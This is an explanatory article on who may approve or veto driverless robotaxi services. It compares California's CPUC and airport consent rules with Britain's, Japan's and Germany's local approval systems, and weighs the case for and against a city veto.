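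San Francisco did have one way to keep Waymo off a street, which was to close it to nearly all private cars. It did this on much of Market Street, downtown, in 2020, and the restriction covered Waymo until Mayor Daniel Lurie relaxed it for robotaxis and some ride-hail cars in 2025. State law lets cities close or restrict streets for ordinary traffic reasons, so a city can use the same power to keep robotaxis off a transit corridor if it is willing to exclude other cars too.

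### What the 2026 CPUC rules do with airport consent

The terms of an airport's consent can be hard for the public to see. After SFO's pilot was approved in September 2025, Waymo (2025) notified the CPUC in a letter of two short paragraphs. Waymo cited the airport's commercial ground transportation permit but did not mention the phases, pickup points or fees. A taxi driver or neighboring city reading the CPUC's file would have learned only that the airport had agreed.

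Baker's September draft would have replaced the company's own statement with the airport's written permission, posted on the CPUC's website. Tesla and Zoox opposed posting it. The SEIU locals wanted more, including the contract and a publicly approved map of where the cars could drive on airport land. The draft did not adopt those requests, so the public would see the permission but not necessarily the contract.

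To serve its first airport, a driverless service would also have had to identify the DMV-approved area covering the airport and update its passenger safety plan for airport risks. For each later airport, the company could instead have attested that its existing plan was enough. A finding in the draft confirms that airports "retain authority" to decide whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers on their property.

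The CPUC dropped its own approval step from the final rules, Hale reported. The airport's decision therefore matters more now, especially for Zoox and the Chinese company WeRide. Both hold pilot permits and can now offer free driverless airport rides if an airport agrees, according to 驾驶美学. Anyone who objects to such a service should now go to the airport before the CPUC. The airport's governing commission or city council usually meets in public.

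### Britain, Japan and Germany

Three national systems give local bodies a formal role in approving driverless services on ordinary streets.

| System | Who is asked | By when | Does a refusal bind? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, taxi-like services | The taxi licensing authority for each area served | Six weeks | Yes, for that authority's area | Short; the government planned to open the scheme in spring 2026 |
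| Japan | The mayor of each municipality on the route | The law's article on permits sets no date | No | Permits since 2023, mostly for small local services |
| Germany | Municipalities in the operating area | The state authority sets the timetable | No, but some cities are the approving authority themselves | Short; large projects have mostly run under test permits |

#### Britain: a veto for taxi licensing authorities

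The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates vehicle approval from permission to carry passengers. Under Part 5, a company can apply for a passenger permit, which lasts up to five years and replaces the ordinary taxi, private hire and bus licenses. The Secretary of State grants permits in England, and Scottish and Welsh ministers grant them in Scotland and Wales.

If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, under section 85 the minister can't grant the permit without the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it would run. The licensing authority is Transport for London in London and usually the local council elsewhere in England. Each authority has six weeks to decide and must give written reasons if it refuses. The minister can't override a refusal, though a company could ask a court to review it. A similar consent rule applies to bus-like services where a public body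 controls the bus network.

Other local bodies have only a right to be consulted. Before granting a permit, the minister must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. A fire brigade could object that the vehicles might block its engines, for example, but it couldn't veto the permit.

The veto belongs to the body that licenses taxis because the permit replaces its licenses. Parliament mostly let councils keep a power they already had. California cities had less power to keep, because the legislature had long ago put charter carriers under the CPUC and left cities to license only taxis.

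The British scheme may produce the patchwork that the CPUC wanted to avoid. Greater Manchester has ten boroughs, and each licenses its own taxis. If one refuses consent, the company can offer its service only in the other nine. Neighboring councils would have a strong reason to agree on common terms. The Act leaves permit conditions to the minister, so a council that wants a condition presumably has to ask for it before it consents.

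#### Japan: the mayor's opinion on one question

Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 under an amendment to its Road Traffic Act. Operators apply for a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. Under Article 75-13, one condition for a permit is that the service must carry people or goods in a way that improves the convenience or welfare of local residents.

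Before granting a permit, the commission must ask the mayor of each municipality on the route whether the service would help residents. It asks the transport ministry about the vehicle. The commission can grant a permit over a mayor's objection, but it would have to find that the service helps residents, contrary to their elected leader's view.

In Japan, benefit to the region is a legal condition of the permit. California has no comparable test. When San Diego's transit agency wanted to argue about whether robotaxis would be good for the region, CPUC staff ruled that subject out of scope.

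The first permit, in May 2023, went to a service in the town of Eiheiji that runs small carts at up to 12 kilometers an hour on a former railway line. A cart hit an unattended bicycle that October, and the service stopped until the following March. Local governments have sponsored many of the later services too, often to replace bus routes that lack drivers. A mayor has little reason to oppose a service the town asked for, so the Japanese record can't show how much weight an objection would carry. A company-run robotaxi fleet in Tokyo, where the mayors of the special wards would give their views, would be a better test.

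#### Germany: approval of the operating area

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and then an authority chosen under state law approves the area, checking whether the roads suit the vehicle and whether the vehicle would disrupt traffic. That authority is expected to consult the municipalities concerned, but they have no veto.

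How much say a German city has depends on its place in the federal system. Hamburg is both a city and a state, so its own transport ministry decides on operating areas. A city such as Cologne or Frankfurt has to persuade a state body. A company that charges passengers also needs a license under the Passenger Transport Act. Cities and districts commonly issue these licenses for taxis and hire cars.

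Few disputes have arisen under the 2021 law to show how this works. The best-known projects, including one in Hamburg run by the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA, have operated under test permits with safety drivers. Hamburg has also been a partner in that testing, so its position is much like that of the Japanese towns.

### Attempts to win local control in the United States

California's most serious attempt was Senate Bill 915, which Senator Dave Cortese of San José introduced in 2024. It would have let cities require their own permits for robotaxi services, cap the number of vehicles and restrict their hours. Fortune's *Waymo approved to expand robotaxi service in California* (2024) reported that officials in Los Angeles and San Mateo County opposed Waymo's expansion at the time and wanted more local say.

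The bill passed the Senate, but Cortese withdrew it in the Assembly. A committee there was ready to remove what he called the "essential element of local control," according to Autobody News' *California Commission Approves Waymo Robotaxi Expansion*. That year the legislature instead passed AB 1777, the law on police notices and emergency zones. Legislators were evidently willing to make companies answer to local officials in some situations, but not to let cities decide whether the service could run. Cortese considered trying again the next year. Two years later, San Diego was still asking for local control.

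San Diego's council passed its resolution on September 14, 2026, a month after the CPUC approved Waymo's service there. The council asked for local control over both autonomous vehicles and artificial intelligence, according to Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*. It was concerned about both jobs and emergency response. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, noted recent cases of robotaxis getting in the way of first responders.

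The resolution couldn't change anything by itself, and it came two weeks after the legislature's two-year session had ended. A new session began in December 2026, and a new governor takes office in January 2027, so a bill introduced now would go before different people than Cortese's did.

In July 2026, Mayor Lurie wrote to the state transportation secretary, whose agency includes the DMV, to ask for tougher robotaxi rules, but he did not ask for a city veto. He blamed gaps in state oversight for much of the July 4 gridlock and cited the December power outage. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) lists his requests: an override system that works, more openness before, during and after major events, and proof that the vehicles can handle large incidents.

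Lurie's request is easier to grant than San Diego's because the DMV could meet most of it under its existing powers, and one standard would apply in every city. It also addresses a gap in the 2026 rules, which let local officials clear driverless cars from an emergency area. A planned fireworks show may not count as an emergency until something has gone wrong. Even where officials had the power to move cars, the mayor wrote, reports indicated that the manual overrides "did not work as designed." Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

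#### Boston and New York

Some East Coast cities have had more power than San Francisco, mainly because their states never opened the roads to driverless cars.

Massachusetts required companies to reach an agreement with each city before testing there. In 2017, Boston used this requirement to make the startup nuTonomy begin in an industrial park, in daylight and good weather, and earn permission for harder conditions and more streets. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, nuTonomy paused testing for several weeks at Boston's request. This is probably the best American example of a city controlling the pace of testing on public streets. However, the cars had safety drivers, and the company didn't have a large base of paying customers who might have complained.

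When Waymo took an interest in Boston in 2025, city councilors proposed an ordinance that would require a study and mandate a human safety operator in every vehicle. Driverless service also needed a change in state law, so the company had to persuade the legislature whatever the council did.

New York State requires a person behind the wheel, and New York City requires its own testing permit. In August 2025 the city gave Waymo a permit for up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn, each with a specialist at the wheel, and required the company to report data. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies that could show local support run limited robotaxi services outside New York City. This would have given towns a role close to the Japanese mayor's. She withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

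Where state law forbids driverless service by default, a company needs new legislation, and cities and unions can bargain over its terms. Once a state has allowed the service, cities and unions have to persuade the legislature to give them a power it chose to withhold. Texas has gone further than California and has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017.

### The case for and against a local veto

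The patchwork argument applies most strongly to small cities. The nine-county Bay Area has 101 cities, and Los Angeles County has 88. If each could refuse, a company might have to route around a suburb or end a trip at its border, and a city of 5,000 people could block journeys between two much larger ones. California had this problem with taxis, which once needed a permit from each city where they operated. A 2017 law limited that requirement to the places where a taxi company is substantially located.

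Supporters of local control can reply that robotaxis are unusually good at following different rules in different places. Their software already limits them to approved areas, and a company can change the map without retraining drivers. That answers the objection to local operating rules, such as a ban on stopping at a particular trolley crossing, but not the objection to a veto, because a car that follows every local rule still can't finish a trip into a city that has refused it. A legislature could deal with this by giving the veto to a county or regional transit agency, or by letting cities set conditions but not refuse entry.

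Another worry is that a council may well protect taxi drivers if it hears from them every week and rarely from future robotaxi riders. San Diego's taxi committee started the local challenge there. KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that transportation workers and labor leaders joined two councilmembers to speak about the expansion on the day of the vote. In R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, Steven Greenhut welcomes robotaxis as a source of choice and competition after the taxi cartel's long hold on the market.

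But the drivers' losses are real, and an elected council is a reasonable place to weigh them. The council might, however, cite safety when its actual reason is to protect drivers. Britain's requirement of written reasons makes that somewhat harder. A list of permitted grounds for refusal, like the CPUC's list for protests, would make it harder still, provided the list included local harms such as blocked transit.

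#### What a delay costs

A veto can also cost lives and injuries if robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace. Suppose a city delays 200 robotaxis that would each drive 150 miles a day, or about 11 million miles a year. Waymo's researchers found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. If every robotaxi mile replaced a human one, a year's delay would mean

$$10.95 \times (2.80 - 0.41) \approx 26 \text{ more injury crashes.}$$

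Robotaxis also drive empty between riders. If 40 percent of their miles were empty, they would replace only 6.6 million human miles, and the figure would fall to about 14. It would fall further if some riders would otherwise have taken the bus. Most of these injuries would be minor. The rates come from Waymo's own study of other cities, so they may not apply to another company at all.

On these assumptions, a six-week consent period like Britain's would lead to between one and three additional injury crashes, and a negotiation as long as SFO's would lead to roughly 45 to 80. The deadline therefore matters a great deal, perhaps more than whether the local body has a veto or only a right to be heard. Six weeks seems a reasonable delay for finding out where the trolley crossings are. Refusing a company indefinitely is much harder to defend if it has Waymo's safety record, though it might be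 reasonable if the company publishes no mileage data.

#### Access and accountability

Access for disabled people is another argument for expansion. The National Federation of the Blind and the American Council of the Blind support driverless cars because many of their members can't drive, and some have had human drivers refuse their guide dogs. A city veto would let people who can drive decide whether blind people get the service. But not all disabled people benefit equally. Waymo's standard car has no ramp, so someone who must stay in a wheelchair can't ride in it, and a car that stops away from the curb can make things worse for the same person. The British Act requires ministers to consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers.

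Temporary limits also burden riders. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events could work in the short term but not permanently, because janitors and emergency room staff still have to travel. Smith also called the July 4 failures a warning sign and said firefighters could be hindered next time.

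The best argument for a local right is accountability for such failures. California's governor appoints the CPUC's commissioners to six-year terms, and the DMV reports to the governor's administration. A San Diego resident whose trolley is stuck behind a robotaxi can vote against a councilmember, who has no power over the permit, but not against the officials who approved it. Japanese-style consultation would only partly fix this, since the mayor could still be overruled. It would at least require the approving agency to consider whether the service is good for the area, which no agency had to do before Waymo started in San Diego.
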